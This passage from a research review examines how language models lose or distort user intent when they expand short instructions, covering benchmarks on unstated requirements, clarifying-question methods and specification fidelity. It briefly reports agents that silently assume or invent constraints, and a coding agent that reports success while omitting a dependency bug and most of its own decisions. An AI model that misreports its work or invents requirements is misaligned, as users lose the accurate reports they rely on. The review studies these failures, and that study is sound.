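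Each prompt then stated ten of a task's twenty requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement was sometimes stated and sometimes left out. Scripts and model graders checked the outputs, and the model graders agreed with people 95.6% of the time. The main comparison used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the instruction left it out, and up to 93.1% less often. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama.

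The type of requirement mattered more than the model. Models reliably met 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as putting a summary at the top, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it might affect the trip. The format figure is based on only about five requirements. The conditional figure is probably too high, because the graders were told to count a requirement as met whenever its condition didn't arise.

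People's own prompts don't make up for this. When Yang and colleagues removed requirements that developers had written in their prompts, models still reliably met 65.2% of them. Only 14.3% of the developers' requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set. So developers mostly wrote down what models do by default and left out the special cases that models miss. The clinic manager could easily do the same, specifying a friendly tone and the clinic's name, which any draft would include, but not thinking of the patient who shares a phone.

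The 41.1% measures agreement with requirements that developers or annotators considered important for the task in general, not with what one particular person wanted. It would presumably be lower for somebody with unusual needs.

Defaults can also change without warning when a model is updated. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates made little difference or helped, but compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A team that regenerates its specifications with a newer model may therefore get different choices from the same instruction.

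Models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt stated many of them, so stating everything does not fully solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. If failures at the 85% rate were independent, fewer than one output in 20 would satisfy all 19. Some requirements conflicted, for instance over formatting, but models met others less often for no apparent reason. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code. Using an automatic search to choose which requirements to state, and leaving the rest to the model's defaults, improved Llama's average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

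These models are now old, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models, but several recent benchmarks come close:

- Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 requests that look simple but depend on unstated requirements about things like privacy, accessibility or serious risks. Agents could discover the requirements by exploring their environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.
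- In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), which tests agents that recommend books, the average success rate was 97.5% when users volunteered their requirements, 75.6% when they volunteered some, and 28.3% when the requirements were hidden.
- GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in this group, often chose the right kind of response in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) but left out content that the checker required. The share of accepted responses rose from 50.79% to 94.40% when the prompt spelled that content out.

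These scores cannot be compared with the 41.1%, because each benchmark defines success differently. They suggest, however, that models that handle stated requirements well still have trouble with unstated ones.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

The kind of information missing from an instruction affects whether anyone notices the gap. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or scheduling a meeting. They wrote each task in full and in six incomplete versions, with the goal, the context (information such as which files to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing.

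The experiment used five models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families, each in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. Each combination was run three times, for 20,160 runs in total. Scoring always used the full version of the task, including any constraints the agent had not been told about.

| What the agent received | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
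|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three categories. Most runs with the goal missing ended with the work unfinished, which a user would notice. Agents finished as often without the constraints as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke a constraint.

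The zero in the last row overstates the effect of simply leaving out a constraint. In the meeting task, the full request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets". The version with missing constraints drops the ban but also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent could reasonably conclude that it should open the packet. The ambiguous version is a little fairer because it still forbids clearly secret material, but in that version the descriptions of the forbidden tools were rewritten to make the tools sound necessary.

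The goal results have a similar weakness. In one task, the correct answer is the number of lines in a file, but the ambiguous instruction is to provide "a suitable summary". Hardly anyone would guess that this means a line count. Agents that asked a question also got no reply, so many of those runs counted as unfinished.

Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when the constraints were. This makes sense because an agent can't easily continue without a goal, but has no sign that a constraint is missing.

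Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped by replacing each run in which an agent asked with the same system's results on the full instruction. When goals were missing, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, it reached only 3.2%, mostly because so few agents had asked. The clinic manager's sentence has a clear goal and no constraints, so it is the kind of instruction agents rarely question.

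Skill at well-specified tasks was a poor guide to how models handled incomplete instructions. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest across the incomplete versions. How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Across the incomplete versions, the average rate of asking was 26.6% with NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the other three harnesses. When an agent asks no questions, the reason may therefore be the harness rather than the clarity of the instruction.

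### Silent assumptions and invented constraints

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, looked at what coding agents do instead of asking a useful question. They took 750 programming problems and rewrote each in three ways: without its goal, without some of its technical conditions, or with vague words in place of precise ones. The agents' instructions told them to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. Failures with vague words fell into three types:

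- **Silent assumptions.** The agent picks a likely meaning and writes the code without mentioning that it made a choice. It might take "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. This was the most common failure when the agent had only one turn.
- **Generic questions.** The agent asks something like "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details it needs.
- **Invented constraints.** The agent makes up a condition, such as "I will assume the data is sorted", and carries on as if the user had agreed to it.

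In a separate test without questions, GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the clarified problems and 8.94% of the ambiguous ones. Its lowest score was 6.71%, on problems with vague words. The size of that drop is a poor guide to everyday instructions, because the prompt for rewriting problems to omit their goals required that nobody could write the correct code without asking. One example became "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." A few sample inputs and outputs can supply much of what a description leaves out. When Richter and Papadakis kept them in underspecified problems, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell by only 12.7 percentage points, to 71.4%.

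Some silent assumptions are reasonable. In one case from Li and colleagues, an instruction to sort a list by "id" was replaced with a vaguer one to "organize" it. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order, as most people would expect, but Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent didn't ask. An agent that asked about every such choice would be tiresome to work with.

A model's wrong guesses are harder to find when the output doesn't mark them as guesses. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that research agents given a vague query can produce a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually with no sign that information was missing. An invented constraint that begins "I will assume" is easier to catch because the reader knows what to check.

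Specifications tend to remove that label. "The system sends the reminder 24 hours before the appointment" reads the same whether the manager asked for 24 hours or the model assumed it. The model invented Clause 14, which cancels appointments when patients don't reply, but the clause is worded as confidently as the ones the manager wanted. A generic question wouldn't have helped much with R10, since a manager who takes privacy for granted would probably answer "No" to "Is there anything else you need?"

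## How much of the intent survives in specifications that models write

People who give a model an idea for some software tend to rate the resulting specification highly. Researchers who score specifications against a detailed list of requirements that the model hasn't seen find large gaps. Both results are probably right, because a person's rating doesn't measure how many of the listed requirements the specification covers.

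### Ways to measure fidelity

Asking someone to rate a specification is the most direct way to find out whether it matches their intent. But people can only judge a draft against what they have in mind while reading it, and the clinic manager is unlikely to think of R10 (the text must not reveal the medical speciality).

Experts can do the rating instead. They are good at spotting vague or contradictory clauses, but they often don't know what the person wanted, so they mostly rate the writing. In *ReqBrain*, Habib, Graziotin and Wagner (2025) trained a model to write requirements and tested, among other things, whether its requirements were "authentic", meaning people can't distinguish them from human-written ones. They define generating requirements as writing them before anyone confirms that they match stakeholders' needs. Clause 14, which cancels appointments when patients don't reply,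 could pass as authentic whether or not the person wanted it.

The third approach is to write down the requirements first, hide the list from the model, and count how many appear in the specification. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 341 games, small apps and websites. The model starts from a request of about ten words, and the hidden list has 193 atomic requirements on average. Another model then labels each requirement as covered, omitted or violated. The model under test can first question a simulated user, so the scores reflect its questioning as well as its elaboration. *SWE-Clar* (2026) instead quizzes the agent about the requirements after it has talked to a client.

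A hidden list of requirements has weaknesses too. Chen and colleagues had a language model reconstruct the requirements from the test cases, scoring rubrics and code of existing benchmarks, and two of them checked the results. A model then removed the details to produce the short request. The list therefore describes one finished design, and many of its details could reasonably have been different. Splitting a document into single requirements can also lose information, as *ReqGenX* (2026) found when models broke up older specifications and tried to rebuild them.

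### Coverage and precision in the clinic example

Seven of the 14 clauses in the clinic draft match items on the manager's 10-item list, which gives 70% coverage and 50% precision. If the four welcome additions also count, precision rises to 79% (11 of 14). The 50% figure is the share of the draft that the manager already had in mind, and the 79% figure is the share that the manager would keep. The 79% figure is more useful for deciding whether to approve the draft, but computing it requires asking the manager about every extra clause.

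If the welcome additions count as intended, they arguably belong on the list of intended requirements too. That list then has 14 entries, and coverage also becomes 11 of 14. This is a little generous to the model, because the list grows only by the model's own additions. A useful requirement that the manager didn't think of and the model didn't include still doesn't count against the draft.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. A lenient grader might accept "a reasonable time of day" for R9 (no texts between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m.), which would bring coverage to 80%. A grader that only checks whether two sentences are on the same topic might also accept "24 hours" for R2's two working days, which would bring coverage to 90%.

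Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, compared model-written requirements for a summer camp system with 53 hidden ones, using software that scores how similar two sentences are. To choose the score at which a requirement would count as covered, they asked three people whether pairs of requirements meant the same thing. These reviewers saw a match in 19 of the 20 pairs that scored 0.85 or higher, but in only 10 of the 20 that scored between 0.80 and 0.85. The researchers used both cut-offs, with 0.80 as the main one, so some of the requirements counted as covered are probably only similar.

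Coverage alone favors long specifications. Suppose the model adds 30 clauses to the clinic draft, and the manager wants only one of them, R10. Coverage rises from 70% to 80% even though the draft is much worse, while precision falls from 50% to 18% (8 of 44). Adding a clause can't lower coverage unless it contradicts an existing one. Quattrocchi and colleagues' formula has the same property, since a hidden requirement counts as covered if at least one generated requirement resembles it, and generated requirements that resemble no hidden one don't lower the score. The researchers capped the models at 50 requirements per attempt, which limits the problem.

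One remedy is to combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. With the stricter precision figure, the original draft scores 58% and the padded draft scores 30%.

Chen and colleagues instead score each requirement 1 if it is covered, 0 if omitted and −1 if violated, then take the average. The clinic draft would get 0.6, with seven requirements covered, R2 violated, and R9 and R10 counted as omitted. Penalising a violation more than an omission seems sensible, because developers will build the wrong number if it is in the specification but may ask about a missing one. However, the score includes only requirements on the hidden list, so the draft would score the same without Clause 14.

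### What people think of specifications for their own ideas

Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, recruited 50 people who each had an idea for software and described it in a web form. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of requirements from a single prompt. A freelance specialist, hired through Upwork, had one hour to do the same without AI tools. The researchers told freelancers who had questions to use their best guess. The person with the idea then rated both documents from 1 to 10 for how well they matched it, without knowing who had written which.

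GPT-4's documents averaged 8.45 and the freelancers' averaged 7.35, a statistically significant difference. The freelancers' scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.3 against 1.3. This may be because GPT-4 wrote for the average user while each freelancer brought a personal interpretation, or because some freelancers were less skilled or less careful.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison:

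- GPT-4's prompt asked for at least 40 requirements, while the freelancers' minimum was 20. The final difference in length was smaller, at about five requirements.
- GPT-4's document was always "Document 01", so any effect of the order would be mixed up with the effect of the author.
- The job post told freelancers to write as many features as possible and to be creative, which is odd advice if the goal is to match somebody else's idea.
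- Both authors worked for Crowdbotics, a software development company that also sponsored the study and could benefit from a result in favour of AI. They put the cost at $0.06 per document for GPT-4 and $100 for a freelancer.

Participants also guessed who had written each document. Documents they believed a person wrote had an average rating of 8.52, compared with 7.38 for those they attributed to AI. Participants may have been biased against AI, or they may have assumed that a document that matched their idea well was written by a person. The second explanation is plausible because the survey asked for the ratings first. Bias is unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead, since about 60% of participants attributed its document to AI and 58% attributed the freelancer's to AI.

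The bigger limitation is how little detail the documents contained. They were lists of one-line features, grouped into categories, and GPT-4 used about 23 tokens (word fragments) per feature. For the clinic, such a list might include "Automatic text reminders before appointments". The manager would give that full marks, even though it doesn't specify the 24 hours, the permitted times or the wording of the message. The study is decent evidence that GPT-4 could choose suitable features for an idea, but weak evidence about the details inside each feature, where most of the clinic draft's problems are.

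Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, studied a smaller step, the rewriting of individual requirements. Twenty-six software engineering students and professionals in Germany each wrote five requirements for a new programming environment. GPT-4o rewrote all 130, taking into account each person's age, education and experience, and the participants compared the revisions with their originals. The typical rating was "better" for readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and alignment with what the person meant.

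Alignment improved the least. When the researchers analysed all 130 ratings separately, the effect size was about 0.85 for the three qualities of the writing and 0.76 for alignment, and participants rated alignment "worse" more often than the others. In their written comments, participants mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or a change of subject nine times. Still, 20 of the 26 participants reported no lost information in any of their revisions.

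In 43% of cases, participants reported that the revision added something important they hadn't mentioned. This suggests that models can recover some unstated intent, although people may have started to want the detail only after reading it.

Participants found factual or logical errors in seven of 130 revisions, a reported rate of 5%. The ten more experienced participants found six of these in their 50 revisions, while the other 16 found one in their 80. If GPT-4o made mistakes equally often for both groups, the less experienced participants should have found about ten. Mircea and colleagues suspect that experienced users are better at noticing errors. If so, the true error rate was at least 12%. This estimate is rough because there were so few errors, and experienced users may have written harder requirements.

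### Clear writing and invented requirements

In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) scored clarity and fidelity separately. They gave five small models 90 app reviews and asked for a requirements specification, using five styles of prompt. One author rated the results from 1 to 5. Fidelity measured how faithfully the specification reflected the reviews, and made-up requirements lowered the score.

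Clarity averaged 3.8 and fidelity about 3. The text was fluent, but the models sometimes added requirements that appeared in none of the reviews. For four of the five models, clarity varied from 3 to 5 depending on the prompt style, while fidelity stayed at 3. The two best combinations of model and prompt style scored 5 for clarity and 3 for fidelity. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest model, usually scored 4 for fidelity but only 2 or 3 for clarity, and its specifications were badly structured.

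These models are small and old (Llama 2 is one of them), and current ones presumably invent less. The study also had only one rater, so agreement between raters is unknown. It is more useful for showing that output can have one of the two qualities without the other than for estimating how often today's models make things up. It also measures fidelity only to what reviewers wrote, which may not be everything they wanted.

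A rewrite can make a specification clearer while making drift worse. Suppose a model replaces "reasonable time of day" in clause 9 with "between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m." An expert would call the new version clearer and easier to test. But the manager wanted no texts before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m., so the clause, which was only vague before, is now wrong.

Software that compares texts can also miss this kind of change. Chen and colleagues used BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, alongside their requirement-by-requirement score. The last column below is calculated from their figures and is a range because the average score doesn't separate points lost to omissions from points lost to violations.

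| Model | Text similarity (BERTScore) | Requirement score (−1 to 1) | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.774 | 0.727 | 73–86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.718 | 0.577 | 58–79% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.717 | 0.521 | 52–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.719 | 0.498 | 50–75% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.703 | 0.357 | 36–68% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.637 | 0.282 | 28–64% |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro differ by only 0.015 in text similarity but by 0.22 in the requirement score, as would be expected if similarity mostly reflects a document's topic and style. Replacing "two working days" with "24 hours" changes few words but turns a covered requirement into a violated one.

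Even the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, leaves a lot of work for a reviewer. For a list of 193 requirements, its score corresponds to between 26 and 53 missing or wrong requirements, even after it has had the chance to ask questions. These figures are approximate because the grading model agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time.

### What happens to image prompts

Image generators have the same problem on a smaller scale, and a bad elaboration is often easy to see in the picture. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing is Believing* that language models often "over-infer" when they expand a prompt, adding details that read well but make no visual sense. In their example, a model expands "a glass of water turned upside down" into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air.

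One test of prompt rewriting used detailed prompts and asked ten questions about each finished image. Images made from the original prompts scored 62.1 with Gemini as the judge. When a Llama 3.1 8B model with no special training in rewriting rewrote the prompts first, the score fell to 55.0, and two other judges also scored the originals higher. Two other untrained rewriters had mixed results, so rewriting doesn't always lower scores.

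Their solution is a rewriter called FaithRewriter. To create its training data, a system draws a picture from a rewritten prompt, and a second model looks for mistakes, corrects the prompt and checks a new picture. FaithRewriter then learns to prefer the corrected prompt to the flawed one. Both prompts are deliberately long, because if the training had compared long rewrites with short originals, the model might have learned simply to write more, much as a specification writer would if judged on coverage alone. The best version scored 74.8 with the same judge.

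Someone might want the floating water, though. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite mistake in a system built at Google. When a user enters a fantastical prompt, the language model may decide that the request is illogical and "fix" it. A milder case may be the paper's example of "square red apples on a tree", which became apples "carved into cuboid shapes". The revised prompt added an explanation of the apples' shape that the user hadn't asked for. Knowledge of physics can't settle whether an impossible detail is a mistake or the point of the picture, because that depends on the user.

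Maestro tries to prevent such changes by turning the original prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions and checking every revision against them. This can catch a lost or altered detail, but it misses most additions. For example, one user asked for a studio close-up of an antique book with gold lettering on the cover. The first rewrite added a mahogany table, a bookshelf and dust motes drifting in the light, and questions about the book and its lettering would not catch the dust.

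Simple rewriting did help on average in Wan and colleagues' tests, raising the score from 0.826 to 0.855 on one set of prompts and from 0.772 to 0.815 on another. But this score also comes from questions about the original prompt, so unwanted additions lower it little. The researchers had also removed every prompt for which the image generator earned a perfect score in any of eight attempts, and those are the prompts a rewriter is most likely to spoil.

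*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open image model, proposes that a prompt rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone, so it should return an already clear prompt essentially unchanged. The report calls such a rewriter a translator rather than an enhancer. Its evidence doesn't show that the rewriter always meets this goal, because the tests count wins and losses over many prompts, and a rewriter can win more often than it loses while still ruining some of them. The rewriter also has to recognise which prompts are clear, which is difficult when it identifies only one reading of an ambiguous phrase.

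The rule doesn't apply directly to specifications, because a developer can't build much from the manager's sentence alone. The closest equivalent is probably for the model to keep everything in the instruction and mark a decision as open when it has no good basis for making it. In clause 2 of the clinic draft, the model could write that the clinic needs to choose when reminders go out, and suggest 24 hours.

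### Why high ratings and low coverage can both be true

Suppose the manager reads the clinic draft and objects only to clause 14. The manager accepts 13 of the 14 clauses, or 93%, and would probably rate the draft highly, even though its coverage is only 70%. Readers judge the clauses they see, so a rating is closer to a generous estimate of precision than to a measure of coverage. Omissions hardly affect the rating unless the reader thinks of them.

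The level of detail matters too. Hymel and Johnson's participants judged a few dozen one-line features, while Chen and colleagues checked 193 separate requirements. A specification can include every requested feature and still get many details wrong. The studies also use different baselines. A score of 8.45 looks good beside a freelancer's hurried work, and "better" in Mircea and colleagues' study means better than the participant's own first attempt. Checking a draft against a hidden list means comparing it with a complete answer, which few people could have written in an hour either.

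Low coverage can make a specification look worse than it is. If the list requires a blue button and the model specifies a green one, the requirement counts as violated even if the user wouldn't care. In a benchmark described in the next section, which arranges requirements as a tree, models that ask no questions cover about half of the requirements. Some of the other half may be details like this.

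But coverage can also hide serious problems, because it usually gives every requirement the same weight. R10 and the start time each count for a tenth of the clinic's score, even though a missing start time would cause confusion and a revealed HIV appointment could do lasting harm. Models also miss some kinds of requirements more than others. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), where models interview simulated users, almost all the models uncovered less than 1% of the hidden preferences about visual style. People might not notice that these were missing from a written specification, but they probably would when they saw the product.

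None of these studies asked people to write down their requirements in detail, rate a model's specification, and then check it against their list. Such a study would show how many missing requirements a satisfied reader had overlooked, and how many of the missing requirements the reader cared about.

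## Asking questions before the specification is written

Asking a few questions first can recover much of the intent that a short instruction leaves out. In one test based on freelance software jobs, asking questions raised a model's success rate from 6% to 49%. The same model reached 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start, so its questions missed a good deal of what it needed. A model asks when it is uncertain how to interpret an instruction, so it doesn't ask about details it has confidently guessed wrong.

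### What works when people do the asking

Analysts have many ways to find out what people need. In a *structured interview*, they prepare their questions in advance, while in an *unstructured* one they follow the conversation. In *card sorting*, people sort cards labeled with concepts into groups. In *protocol analysis*, people think aloud while doing a task. In *laddering*, the analyst builds a hierarchy from the person's answers.

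Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, pooled the experiments comparing such techniques. Interviews, preferably structured, were among the most effective, and card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Diagrams and other intermediate representations brought no significant benefit, and the analyst's experience did not seem to matter. Davis and colleagues called these findings preliminary because hardly anyone had replicated the experiments.

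*Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) is the fuller review. It started with 564 publications and could use 26, which reported 30 studies. Those studies tested 43 techniques on 50 outcomes but produced only 100 results, so few of them measured the same thing and a meta-analysis was impossible. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, describe the method used instead as similar to counting votes. If two experiments compare similar techniques and both find that the same one works better, confidence in that finding increases. Interviews performed best, laddering did almost as well, and card sorting and protocol analysis did much worse.

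Their update added 13 studies from nine papers and supported the same ranking. But only three of the nine papers contributed to the results, and these came from a wood science journal, a marketing journal and a 1988 AI conference, so they are at best indirect evidence about software. The evidence that structured interviews work better also comes from only a handful of experiments, which Carrizo, Dieste and López consider too few for a meta-analysis (*Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*). Practitioners still seem to prefer unstructured interviews, and Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo treat the overuse of open interviews as a problem to solve (*Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection*).

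The finding on experience has become more complicated since 2006. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2024) reports that more years of professional and development experience appeared to make analysts less effective when the subject was familiar, while no type of experience made a difference when it was unfamiliar. One possible explanation is that experienced people assume answers instead of asking for them, as a knowledgeable model might.

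The reviews compare ways of asking questions, and their main lesson for models is probably that prepared, specific questions work better than an open-ended conversation. They don't establish how many questions are worth a busy person's time.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the question:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the time needed to fix it later, and c is the time needed to ask, including the wait for a reply. Suppose the model is about to write that reminders go out 24 hours ahead, there is a 30% chance that the manager wants something else, and changing the finished system would take 8 hours. The expected rework from guessing is 2.4 hours, so if asking takes 1 hour, the model should ask. If the chance of being wrong were only 5%, the expected rework would be 0.4 hours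 and the model should guess. The break-even point is a 12.5% chance of being wrong.

Applying the rule to one decision at a time can lead to too few questions. Suppose a draft contains twenty guesses, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. No single guess justifies interrupting the manager for an hour, but together they add up to 8 hours of expected rework. If the manager could answer all twenty questions in one three-hour session, asking would be better. Much of the time lost to a question comes from the interruption, and a batch of questions interrupts the manager only once.

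Some questions are unnecessary even though the stakes are high. If the model is unsure about R10 (the text must not reveal the medical speciality), it can include the cautious clause, which has almost no downside, and let the manager remove it.

The rule also assumes that the answer would change what the model does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive could settle the choice. Asking which airline they prefer wouldn't help, even though that question can have a higher *information gain*, meaning that it reduces uncertainty about the traveller more.

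They define the value of a question as

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where h is the conversation so far and z is the missing information. Q is the expected result if the agent asks about z and then continues, and V is the expected result if it continues without being made to ask. Both include any cost of interaction, so asking is worthwhile when g is positive. The value also depends on the agent. An answer that the agent ignores is worth nothing, and one that it misuses does harm.

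To estimate g, the researchers run the same agent several times from the same point in a conversation, with and without the question, and compare the results. They train a small predictor on the differences while training the agent on the same runs. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, this method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. But it requires a simulator that knows the user's real goal, and nobody has one for the clinic manager.

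Outside a simulator, p is hard to estimate. A model that considers only one reading will put p near zero, so no plausible L would justify a question. This is consistent with AM-BENCH, where agents rarely asked about missing constraints.

### Looking for disagreement between drafts

A system can estimate a model's uncertainty about a task by having it do the task several times and checking whether the results differ. ClarifyGPT, which Mu, Shi and colleagues published in 2024, applies this method to code. The model writes several programs from the same description, and the system runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the model uses the differences to write a question for the user.

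The method can raise false alarms, because a bug in one program can make two programs disagree even when the description is clear. A worse problem for intent drift is that the method can miss a wrong assumption. If every sample makes the same one, the outputs agree and the user gets no question. This would have happened on the problems where all ten of Richter and Papadakis's programs made the same mistake. A model that writes "24 hours" in all ten drafts would look certain about the clinic's timing, even though it has no information about this clinic.

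More samples help only if the model sometimes produces the other reading. Using several models might help a little more, but they would probably share this default, because many defaults come from conventions that all of them have learned.

### Testing the questions themselves

In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) start by having the model propose as many questions as it can, and then discard most of them.

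In each round of proposals, the model makes one attempt with the existing list in view and another with only the description, so that the list doesn't restrict its ideas. It merges duplicates and stops after two rounds in a row bring nothing new, or at a fixed limit. It then writes two plausible answers to each question. A question has to pass three checks:

- **Relevance.** The answers must describe different required behaviour. "Which programming language should we use?" would fail.
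- **Resolution.** The description must not already contain the answer. "Should reminders go by text or email?" would fail, because the manager wrote "Text patients". To reject a question here, the model has to quote the words that settle it.
- **Behaviour.** The model writes three programs for each answer, and the system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if two of the three programs agree on it. The question passes if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

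The question about the reminder's timing could have two answers, 24 hours or two working days before the appointment. If the appointment is at 10 a.m. on Monday, the three programs for the first answer would send the text on Sunday morning and the three for the second would send it on Thursday morning, so the question would pass. Requiring two matching programs for each answer makes it less likely that a single bug caused the difference.

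After these checks, the model picks one question at a time, taking earlier answers into account, until it decides to stop or has asked five.

CONTRA partly avoids the blind spot, although Fang and colleagues don't discuss it in those terms. Ten ordinary drafts might all use 24 hours, but programs written for "two working days" have to behave differently. The model still has to generate the question, so it could miss a requirement as easy to overlook as R10.

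The behaviour check also measures only whether the answer changes the output, not how much the change matters. Choosing between "Dear Ms Smith" and "Hi Anna" changes the text just as surely as choosing whether to name the HIV clinic. Somebody still has to judge how important each question is, which is the L in the rule.

Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with direct prompting, Ask-or-Assume and ClarifyGPT on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Direct prompting lets the model decide whether to ask a question. In Ask-or-Assume, by Edwards and Schuster, a second agent reviews the proposed action and requests a clarification if needed. Each incomplete task came with a list of key questions. The figures below are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

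| Method | Share of its questions that matched a new key question | Share of key questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA asked the most key questions and the fewest useless ones, but it still missed 62% of the key questions. Its own filters caused some of these misses. With GPT-5-mini, removing one filter, the behaviour check, raised the share of key questions asked from 34.6% to 38.9%, but also led to more useless questions.

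Ready-made coding tools asked even fewer of the key questions. With the same smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code asked 6.3% of them, OpenHands 8.4% and CONTRA 20.7%. OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of the tasks whose instructions were already complete, compared with 5% for each of the other two.

The better questions made little difference to the finished code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs were correct under CONTRA, 64.0% under ClarifyGPT and 62.5% with direct prompting, even though CONTRA asked more than twice as many of the key questions as direct prompting. Perhaps the model's guesses were usually right, so the answers mostly confirmed what it would have done anyway. By the rule above, such questions aren't worth asking, even if the benchmark labels them as key. Or perhaps the model got useful answers and then wrote faulty code. The results don't show which explanation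 is correct.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that reports decisions after the work is done. In their demonstration, the request is "Add Brotli decoding support" (Brotli is a compression format). The agent reports success, but the package still accepts version 1.21.1 of a supporting library, and the feature needs 1.25 or later. Somebody with an older version would get no Brotli support and no warning. The agent also enables every format the library can detect, although the request mentions only Brotli.

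In a test on 40 small tasks, the plugin collected 262 such decisions, 116 of which the agent did not mention in its own account. The agent explained what the request left open, what it chose and what it could have done instead for 2.9% of the decisions in its final replies without the plugin, and for 46.3% with it. Listing decisions afterwards may suit low-stakes, reversible choices better than asking in advance, since the person can read the list once and object to the few they disagree with.

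### A tree of small choices

Programs are easy to run and compare, but a long specification in plain language is not. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, break the specification into small topics and ask about each one. Their system starts from a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and works as follows:

1. The model turns the request into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules, and user experience. Each leaf is a small topic.
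2. It goes to the next unfinished leaf, completing one branch before starting another.
3. It asks the user about that topic, mainly with multiple-choice or ranking questions. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
4. It condenses the answers into a short statement of preference and adds this to a running record.
5. It revises the tree in light of the record, so later questions can build on earlier answers.
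6. When no unfinished leaf remains, it writes a product requirements document from the tree and the record.

This looks much like laddering with prepared questions, which the research on human analysts would support. It could also bring out things that people take for granted, such as R10. If a privacy topic offered a choice between naming the department, naming only the doctor and naming neither, the manager could immediately pick "neither".

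The order of questions matters too. If the manager says early on that the purpose is to refill cancelled slots, the model can add a topic about how much notice the clinic needs. An early misunderstanding can also affect later questions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences may amplify it.

They tested the system with a *sandwich* design, which comes from research on supervising models that are more capable than their users. The model sits between a non-expert and an expert. The non-expert knows what they want but can't write or check a professional document. The expert can judge the document but doesn't help write it. If the non-expert's guidance works, the document should satisfy the expert.

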